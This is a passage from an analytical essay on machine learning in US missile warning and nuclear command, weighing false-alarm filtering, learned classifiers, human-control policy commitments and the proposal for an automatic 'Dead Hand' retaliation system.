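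Reim also reports about 1,200 false alarms for every real launch. An 80% cut would leave 240, raising the share of tracks that are real from about 0.08% to 0.4%. People can't be examining all of these alarms. Six real missiles a day, a low figure for the Buckley ground station, would mean about 216,000 false alarms a month, but C4ISRNET reports that Space Force personnel track "thousands of potential missile incidents each month". Presumably older software discards most of the false tracks first, or the two figures measure different things.

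More seriously, neither report gives the number of real missiles the new software rejects. Any filter could remove all false tracks by rejecting everything, so an 80% cut is impressive only if the software rejects extremely few real missiles. At six launches a day, rejecting one real missile in 1,000 would mean missing about two a year.

Machine learning is further along in the radars, though for missile defence rather than for the first warning. The Missile Defense Agency's Advanced Object Classification software helps classify the objects that the Upgraded Early Warning Radars track while a missile coasts, when it may have released decoys. An agency notice reposted on the procurement site BidNet Direct describes 37 algorithms and the use of machine learning "to improve overall classification results". MeriTalk's *MDA seeks input to enhance threat identification software* describes the first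 version as delivered. The next version was still in market research when DefenseScoop reported on it in October 2025.

The notice also asks for software that the government can quickly reconfigure for new threats without going back to the developer. That would shorten the delay in updating written rules. The Air Force takes nearly the opposite approach to nuclear weapon software, where every change leads to more testing. The difference may be reasonable, since a wrong label in missile defence could waste an interceptor but could not launch a nuclear weapon.

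Mishra and Reiner describe NORAD's Pathfinder as machine learning. It appears to be in use already, but they give no error rate, so an outsider can't tell whether it finds aircraft and missiles that older software missed or mainly presents the same tracks more conveniently.

The newest project, the "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", is only a plan. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, invited proposals for it in September 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that it would combine live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor data, and secret intelligence reports. It should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. Vendors had until 24 September to reply.

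ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) adds that the tools should distinguish closely spaced objects, even when the data are poor. Companies would demonstrate them in an unclassified test environment, and a successful prototype could lead to a production contract without another competition. An unclassified test can show that the software is fast, but it may show much less about how well it handles real warning data.

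| Project | What it does | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| False Track Reduction | Removes false tracks from satellite data | Developed, with operational use planned for 2025 |
| Advanced Object Classification 1.0 | Classifies coasting objects for missile defence | Delivered |
| Advanced Object Classification 1.1 | Adds algorithms and more machine learning | Planned, with market research in October 2025 |
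| Pathfinder | Merges air and missile data for NORAD | Apparently in use |
| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Combines sensor data with intelligence | Planned, with proposals due in September 2026 |

Scharre and Depp (2026), who had written about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, judged in June that putting AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They say that work continues on cybersecurity for nuclear command systems, but that the department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. The projects in the table are compatible with that judgement, because most of them serve missile defence or general surveillance as well as nuclear warning, though they could still change what NORAD's officers see.

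### An unfamiliar missile

A new type of missile is a good test of both methods, since neither the programmers nor the training data have met it before. Suppose software has to tell two known types apart by how long their engines burn. Type A burns for three minutes and type B for two. With these invented figures, a simple learned model might calculate:

*probability of type A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−4 × (burn time − 2.5)))*

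The formula gives a normal type A missile, which burns for three minutes, an 88% probability of being type A. If another country launches a new missile that burns for four minutes, the formula gives it 99.8%, a higher probability than for a real type A, even though the training data included no such missile. This happens because training set only the boundary between the two types, and a burn time of four minutes is further from that boundary than three.

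A careful written rule would accept a match only within, say, 0.3 minutes of a known burn time and would otherwise return "unknown", so an operator would know to wait for better tracking. An operator who saw the learned model's output, "type A, 99.8%", might instead expect type A's range. The Defense Innovation Unit asks for "confidence-scored alerts" in its plan, but a high score is informative only when the new event resembles the ones on which engineers tested the model.

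But the written rule could fail worse if the new missile had a cooler exhaust, so that its brightness always stayed just below the detection threshold. The rule would never report the missile, and the operator would see an empty screen with no sign of a problem. A model that had learned how rockets climb and accelerate might still recognise the faint track, or it might classify the track as background if every rocket in its training data was bright.

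| What is new about the missile | What an operator using fixed rules might see | What an operator using a learned model might see |
|---|---|---|
| Longer burn than any known type | "Unknown", or the nearest known type if the rule is crude | A known type with a high confidence score |
| Cooler exhaust | Nothing until radar detects it | An early alert, or nothing |

Engineers can combine the strengths of fixed rules and learned models by adding a written check that overrides the model when an event is unlike anything in its training data. This check can be as simple as the 0.3-minute limit when there is only one measurement, but it is much harder to write when there are thousands, because every new event is unusual in some way and someone has to decide which differences matter.

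### Whether learned models would reduce false alarms

Learned models can probably reduce the number of false tracks. Glare from clouds is nearly ideal training material because it is common, varied and hard to describe in rules, and satellites have recorded it for decades. The 80% figure comes from Northrop, which makes the software, but a large reduction is plausible. A good learned filter might have rejected the five false missile detections by Soviet satellites in 1983.

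It would not have prevented the most serious known American false alarms, those of November 1979 and June 1980, because the sensors did not cause them. Agahi suggests that AI could also look for unusual patterns that indicate faulty equipment, which is closer to what caused those alarms, but NORAD used ordinary checking programs for this after June 1980.

Fault monitoring is still one of the more attractive uses of machine learning, because a mistake may lead only to an unnecessary inspection. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* describes a single success, in which an AI monitoring tool identified a satellite component on its way to failure, but this is the company's own account.

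The main objection to learned models in warning is that their errors are harder to anticipate and explain. Engineers can calculate the sun angles at which glare is likely, so officers can be suspicious of a detection at those times. With a learned filter, engineers can identify the conditions that cause errors only by collecting its mistakes. When NORAD telephones a sensor site to ask why the software reported a missile, an operator with a written rule can answer that the brightness crossed the threshold three times, and can look at those three images. An operator with a learned model may have to answer with a score of 0.97. Engineers can estimate which measurements affected the score most, but an estimate is a weaker explanation and might not arrive in time.

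Large written programs can be nearly as hard to understand as learned models, as the false alarm of November 1979 showed. Filtering can also make the remaining false tracks harder to reject, because a filter removes the easy ones first and those left tend to look more like missiles. Officers would see fewer false alarms, get less practice at rejecting them, and have more reason to trust the next one. Cutting false tracks by 80% therefore doesn't cut the risk of a mistaken launch by 80%, and might barely affect it, because that risk depends on the rare alarm that convinces everybody.

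### Letting a model flag events and rules confirm them

An obvious compromise is to let a learned model flag possible launches and have written rules and people confirm them. How well this works depends on whether the model can add reports, remove them or only change their order. Suppose the rules and the model each catch 95% of real missiles and each wrongly accept 10% of false tracks, and that their mistakes are independent. (The figures are invented again.)

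| Arrangement | Real missiles caught | False tracks accepted out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 95% | 100 |
| Model flags, then rules must confirm | 90% | 10 |
| Either one can report | 99.75% | 190 |
| Rules report, and the model only ranks the reports | 95% | 100, with the likeliest missiles first |

Requiring a learned model to confirm what the rules accept removes nine tenths of the false tracks, but it doubles the number of missed missiles. That trade-off could be good for routine surveillance but terrible for warning of a nuclear attack. Letting either the rules or the model report a track alone reduces missed missiles but would leave people with nearly twice as many false tracks to check.

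The model also may not be an independent check on the rules, because both use the same satellite data and an unusual cloud could cause errors in both. Radar remains the more valuable check once a missile is in its view.

The safest arrangement for nuclear warning is probably to keep the existing rules and never let the model delete their reports. The model could rank those reports and add events that the rules missed, clearly labeled as unconfirmed by any rule. If the model failed silently, operators would then lose only some time. Waiting five seconds for the model's answer would use little of the three minutes that warning teams have for their first assessment in Blair's timeline.

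It is unclear from public descriptions whether Northrop's software deletes the tracks it classifies as false or only marks them. That detail matters more here than the 80% figure. The Defense Innovation Unit's plan also leaves the human role open. According to Military Times, the system's alerts should support analysts who approve each step, people who only supervise, or fully "automated workflows". The same software could therefore run with or without human confirmation, depending on how a commander set it up.

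## Why the decision to launch stays with people

American policy limits how far a commander could let such software run without human confirmation. The government has promised several times that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, but the promises differ in legal force and in how much of the chain from sensor to missile they cover.

### What the government has promised

The broadest promise is in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), which commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Congress requires such reviews, but this one set out the Biden administration's plans and replaced guidance from 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2023). The promise is therefore policy rather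 than law, and a later administration can replace it.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made almost the same promise in a United Nations working paper, which did not mention AI. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, adds in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the State Department put similar words into a draft declaration on military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

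In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. China's official summary included a similar statement, the newspaper Dawn reported. The statement is political and binds neither country. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the warning before it or the launch after it.

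General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate decision-making". In testimony that Shanahan quotes, Cotton added that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Cotton was telling Congress what he intended, and his statements do not bind his successors.

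The only statute among these texts is the U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual act that authorises defence spending. It states a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards it names include checks that orders are genuine and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out the President's decisions on nuclear weapons.

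The section on AI and nuclear weapons in the FY2025 NDAA uses "should" rather than "shall", and it contains no ban, penalty or reporting duty. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, overstates its effect in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, which claims that it "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making. Congress has written firmer rules about nuclear forces. For example, the 2026 act moved a long-standing ban on deploying fewer than 400 ICBMs into the permanent legal code, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*

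| Text | Status | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy of one administration | Actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Political statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Defence authorisation act for 2025 | Law, in the form of a statement of policy | Human actions in carrying out the President's decisions |
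| STRATCOM testimony, 2025 | A commander's statement of intent | Not specified, but AI stays subordinate to people |

### Whether the promises reach warning software

The 2022 review goes further than the other texts because it includes informing the President, which is the purpose of warning software. But the sentence doesn't define "critical" or "in the loop". Critical actions can't be meant to include every detection, because software already turns sensor readings into tracks without anyone approving each one.

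On a looser reading, officers need only assess a warning before it reaches the President. This matches the procedure at NORAD, but it permits a great deal of new automation in earlier steps. Suppose a learned filter deletes most tracks before an officer sees them. Officers still assess every warning they receive, so the arrangement appears to comply. But if the filter deletes the track of a real missile, nobody assesses it or tells the President about it. The review does not specify whether deleting a track is an action "critical to informing" the President.

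Congress was more encouraging about AI in warning, saying in a non-binding part of Section 1638 that AI could strengthen "the security of critical strategic communications and early warning networks". The text mentions only the networks' security, which could mean protecting them from hackers. It neither authorises nor forbids using a model to decide whether a bright spot is a missile, though Encode reads the section as allowing AI in early warning.

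These differences would matter if someone proposed a computer that could launch missiles on instructions a President had left in advance. A lawyer could argue that it met the Lima wording because a human had already made the decision. It would be much harder to reconcile with the 2022 review or the 2025 act, since both require people to take part when the decision is carried out.

### The case for automatic retaliation

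Two specialists in nuclear deterrence have proposed such a computer. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, reason as follows:

1. New Russian and Chinese weapons are cutting the time between the detection of an attack and its arrival.
2. That time may soon be too short for a President to decide and send an order, especially if the first weapons damage the command network.
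3. An enemy who believes this may think that a surprise attack could succeed, which weakens deterrence.
4. The other ways of dealing with the problem have serious drawbacks of their own.

The 2019 article "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" concludes that the United States may need a system that would itself detect an attack, choose a response from those the President has already approved, and order it.

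They considered three alternatives. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting ICBMs on roads and railways, but it would have to accept many American deaths before responding. It could improve its intelligence and attack first when an enemy seemed about to strike, which they call antithetical to American values. Or it could place its own fast weapons near Russia and China in the hope that shared danger would lead to arms control, but this fails if one country refuses to negotiate.

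Lowther and McGiffin are less certain than their article's title suggests. They write that AI "is no panacea" and that their main concern is the shrinking time to respond, rather than this particular remedy. They acknowledge that a learning system would be hard to build because it could not practice nuclear war repeatedly.

Five years later, their War on the Rocks article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* gave more detail. A newly elected President would work through a comprehensive set of possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the President the prepared response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would select the closest prepared response and authorise it. During a crisis, the President could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy that it was on.

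The final step would follow written rules, but trained algorithms could help interpret the sensor data. Several algorithms of different design would perform each task, and the system would pass on the result only if they all agreed. It would refer any disagreement to a person.

It would make sense for a President to spend a few days on this proposal's scenarios even without the automatic mode or a computer to store the answers. The two authors write that Presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a President would face the decision without having practised it. A President who had worked through the scenarios would probably question a briefing better.

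### How much time the new weapons take away

In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied that the threat has changed far too little to support the argument. He points out that a hypersonic glide vehicle takes longer than an ordinary ICBM to travel a long distance. Its path is harder to predict, so officers may not know where it will land, but they would have more time. It also launches on a large rocket, which infrared satellites are built to detect.

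He is similarly unimpressed by Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with intercontinental range. It threatens coastal cities and ports, but it can't reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska.

Cruise missiles fired from near the coast are a better example for Lowther and McGiffin. They quote a RAND engineer who says that a hypersonic one might arrive six minutes after launch. At five times the speed of sound, roughly 1.5 km/s at the height where such missiles fly, it could cover about 540 km in that time. A submarine in the Atlantic could therefore threaten Washington that quickly, but the Minuteman silos are all more than 540 km from the sea. Such an attack threatens the President and the command network more than it threatens the silos. O'Brien notes that Soviet submarines with cruise missiles posed a similar threat during the Cold War.

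### Whether retaliation has to be fast

Submarines at sea would survive an attack on the silos and could respond hours or days later. The Department of Defense relies on this kind of resilience in its 2022 review, which states that American forces can withstand an initial attack and do not depend on launching under attack. An enemy that expects retaliation from submarines gains much less by destroying the silos quickly.

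Surviving submarines still need an order, however. If an attack killed the President and cut communications, the missiles might be intact with nobody to authorise their use. This is the most serious problem Lowther and McGiffin raise, but a faster computer is only one way to deal with it. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, duplicate communication links and restoring mid-air refuelling to the President's aircraft. He also mentions the British letter of last resort, sealed instructions that the prime minister leaves aboard each missile submarine.

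Another way is to let other people give the order. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances. An officer might use that authority wrongly, but could still notice that a warning made no sense.

### What prepared choices would miss

A comprehensive set of scenarios would be large. Four possible attackers, five sizes of attack, four kinds of target and three levels of prior tension make 240 combinations. A President who spent ten minutes on each would need 40 hours, and the answers might be out of date after the next change in relations with Moscow.

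Matching a real attack to the list is also difficult. Suppose the President has chosen a limited response to an attack by 10 missiles and a full response to an attack by 500. The system detects 60. The nearest scenario by number is the attack by 10, so the system orders the limited response. But the 60 might be the first part of a much larger attack, or might be heading for another country. Waiting to find out would sacrifice some of the speed the system was built to provide. Officers would have the same difficulty, but they could consider possibilities that nobody had put on the list.

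War would also make a launch computer's data less reliable. O'Brien expects an enemy to feed false data to American sensors before a crisis, then attack the satellites and communication lines during it. He contrasts this with the board game Go, in which computers beat the best human players but always have the position of every piece. A launch computer might have to determine whether a sensor had gone silent because of a fault, a conventional attack or the start of a nuclear one. If its programmers made it very tolerant of missing data, it might fail to respond to a real attack on the command network, which is the kind of attack its advocates want it to answer.

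The beliefs of a computer model's designers can also affect its results. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, a Soviet program called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike from data that officials had selected. The data tended to confirm their belief that the United States was aggressive, and the program's output contributed to the war scare of 1983.

### A false alarm in automatic mode

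Requiring several algorithms to agree would remove many errors, but realistic test data like those of November 1979 could satisfy all of them. A rule that checked the result against direct sensor data would probably have rejected that alarm, as the officers did. Lowther and McGiffin want confirmation by both satellites and radar, but such a check works only if its data arrive by a route the fault has not affected.

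Sending disagreements between the algorithms to a person is sensible, but the system would then save no time in doubtful cases. It would still act alone when all the algorithms agreed, even if they were all wrong.

The risk has to be set against any attacks that the system deters. Take the invented shared fault from earlier, which makes satellites and radars raise a false alarm together on one day in 10,000. If the President leaves the system on automatic for a 30-day crisis, the chance of a launch on a false alarm is:

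*1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%*

Suppose that without the system the odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000 each day, or about 3% over the month. If a mistaken launch is as bad as an attack, automatic mode has to prevent at least a tenth of attacks to be worthwhile. If the crisis makes these double false alarms ten times as common, their chance over the month also rises to about 3%, and the system would have to prevent nearly every attack to break even. This leaves out the chance that people would have believed the same false alarm. Nobody has measured any of these rates, but the example shows why deterrence alone can't settle the question.

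O'Brien also objects that a computer can't be held accountable, quoting an IBM training document from the 1970s. This is a good argument against a machine that works out its own response, but a weaker one against the later proposal, because the President would have chosen each response and switched the system on. Still, the President could not take responsibility for judging the particular warning, since no person would have judged it.

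A computer with authority to launch missiles would also attract hackers. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system did so. The temptation would presumably be stronger if the weakness were in a computer that could launch missiles.

### The Soviet comparison

Supporters of automatic retaliation often mention Perimeter, a Soviet system that Western writers call the Dead Hand. It is consistently described as able to send launch orders by rocket if ordinary communications failed, but descriptions differ on how much people had to do.

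Lowther and McGiffin cite a history by David Hoffman that calls the Soviet Perimeter system "ultrafast and automated" once Soviet leaders had given the order. Schwartz and Horowitz write that leaders first had to turn the system on. It then used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, also write that people were to remain fully involved. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has said that Perimeter still works and has been improved, but this is hard to verify.

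If the account with the bunker is right, Perimeter is a poor precedent for the American proposal. It waited for nuclear explosions, which are far better evidence of an attack than a track on a screen, and then left the launch to a person. A false satellite warning could not have set it off, whereas the system Lowther and McGiffin describe would respond to missiles still in flight.

Perimeter also suggests that a country worried about losing its leaders can wait for the explosions instead of acting on early warning, provided that enough weapons and some means of ordering their launch survive. The United States had its own rockets for broadcasting launch orders, but according to Reiner and Wehsener, it never built them into a system like Perimeter, for fear of accidents.

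### Whether automation makes a threat more believable

Lowther and McGiffin assume that an enemy would take an automatic threat more seriously. This is plausible. A leader who threatens nuclear war may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat could be suicidal. A computer doesn't factor in that risk unless someone programs it to. Handing it the decision is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, so that the other driver knows you can't swerve.

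Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They first read a vague version of the warning, then one in which Putin explicitly threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon, either by his own decision or through an AI system that launches automatically. In both explicit versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

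The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, and the second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. The second dropped a sentence that told participants a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, which made the two explicit threats more alike. The third, in October 2024, had 117 members of Parliament, who each read all three versions. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that Putin would carry out himself.

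| Effect of automation | First public sample | Second public sample | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems more likely if NATO defies the threat | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Less support for defying the threat | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
| Accidental nuclear use seems more likely | Yes, by 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |

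Oddly, the politicians were less willing to defy the automated threat, although they did not think it clearly more likely to end in nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or found it easier to justify backing down. But a difference of 9 percentage points among 117 politicians is only about ten people, so the finding needs repeating.

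Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first experiment, 35% of participants thought nuclear use was more likely than not after the vague threat, compared with 56% after an explicit one. Support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54% to 45%.

These experiments give Lowther and McGiffin only a little support. The experiments tested a Russian threat made to protect a conquest, while the American system would be meant to deter a first strike. Participants also knew for certain that the system was on, whereas a real enemy might suspect a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz write that their findings do not suggest countries should build such systems. They are more worried that an aggressive government might find the idea attractive.

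### Whether a person with minutes to decide is in control

Other critics think people already have too little control. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review* argues that the nuclear forces are still set up so that a President could have ten minutes to decide, and that a launch based on faulty information would be irreversible. In that 2022 review, the Department of Defense maintains that good sensors leave the President enough time to learn the facts and weigh the options, and it expects no shortage of time in the scenarios it considers most plausible. Both can be right, because the Department is describing the most likely crises and its critics are describing the worst one, in which a promise of human control is least reassuring.

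Shanahan is more concerned about machines that shape what leaders believe than about a machine that launches missiles, which he thinks governments can forbid fairly easily. For example, an intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise reports, and the summary might influence a nuclear briefing without anyone mentioning the model. In a crisis there may be no time to ask whether one was used. The President would make the decision personally, as every American promise requires, but could still be basing it on the model's mistake.

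Reiner and Wehsener identified 99 American nuclear command systems from public sources in 2019 and judged that about 39% were plausible candidates for deep learning. If the same share held for the highest estimate of the total, 240 systems, about 93 would be candidates. If each of those gave a correct result 99.9% of the time, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one was wrong at a given moment would be about 9%. Most such errors would be harmless, since many of these systems handle radio signals rather than warnings. None of the designers Reiner and Wehsener spoke to said they intended to add deep learning.

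Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony, which Shanahan quotes in the same article, or with Northrop's work on machine learning for the warning satellites. Shanahan's statement may be true of the decision to launch, but it is doubtful for the information used to make it.

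People who debate autonomous weapons often ask for "meaningful human control" but have not agreed on a definition. "In the loop" is no more exact. American officials objected to that phrase in the United Nations discussion of autonomous weapons, two years after their government used it in the nuclear review. The "positive human actions" in the 2025 act are easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a launch requires someone to turn a key, though the person turning it may understand nothing about the attack.

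A more useful definition would require that nothing happens unless the person acts, that the person has evidence from outside the software being checked, and that there is time to use it. The officers at Strategic Air Command in November 1979 would meet all three requirements, since they had direct sensor data and used it within minutes. A missile crew would meet only the first. A President whom STRATCOM briefs nine minutes after a launch, before any radar confirmation, would also meet the first but have little independent evidence. The same President, deciding the next day whether to use submarines, could meet all three.

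Shanahan would require anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options to disclose it. Shanahan also wants the military to map how AI in ordinary intelligence and weapon systems could influence nuclear decisions, and to give the results to senior leaders before a crisis. Disclosure would take little effort, and officers would know which reports to question. It would help less in the shortest crises, when officers wouldn't have time to read the originals even if they knew a model had written the summary.

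### Missile defence

The 2022 review's promise concerns the use of nuclear weapons, and the Lima statement is narrower still. Neither covers the interceptors that the United States would fire at incoming missiles, because these carry no nuclear warheads, so the Pentagon can automate missile defence much further without breaking either.

There are good reasons to automate interception. An interceptor has to meet its target in flight, so a delay that would be acceptable in a briefing can make it miss. A mistaken interception also usually does less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch, although Patriot batteries in Iraq killed three friendly airmen. The Missile Defense Agency already plans to add more machine learning to the software that classifies objects for its interceptors.

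Missile defence can still affect nuclear warning. A long-range interceptor launches on a large rocket, which another country's sensors could detect and its officers might misread. The Upgraded Early Warning Radars also supply tracks for both missions, so a label that a learned model produced for an interceptor could reach the officers at NORAD. It would then help to inform the President, and the 2022 review does not make clear whether a person would have to check it first.
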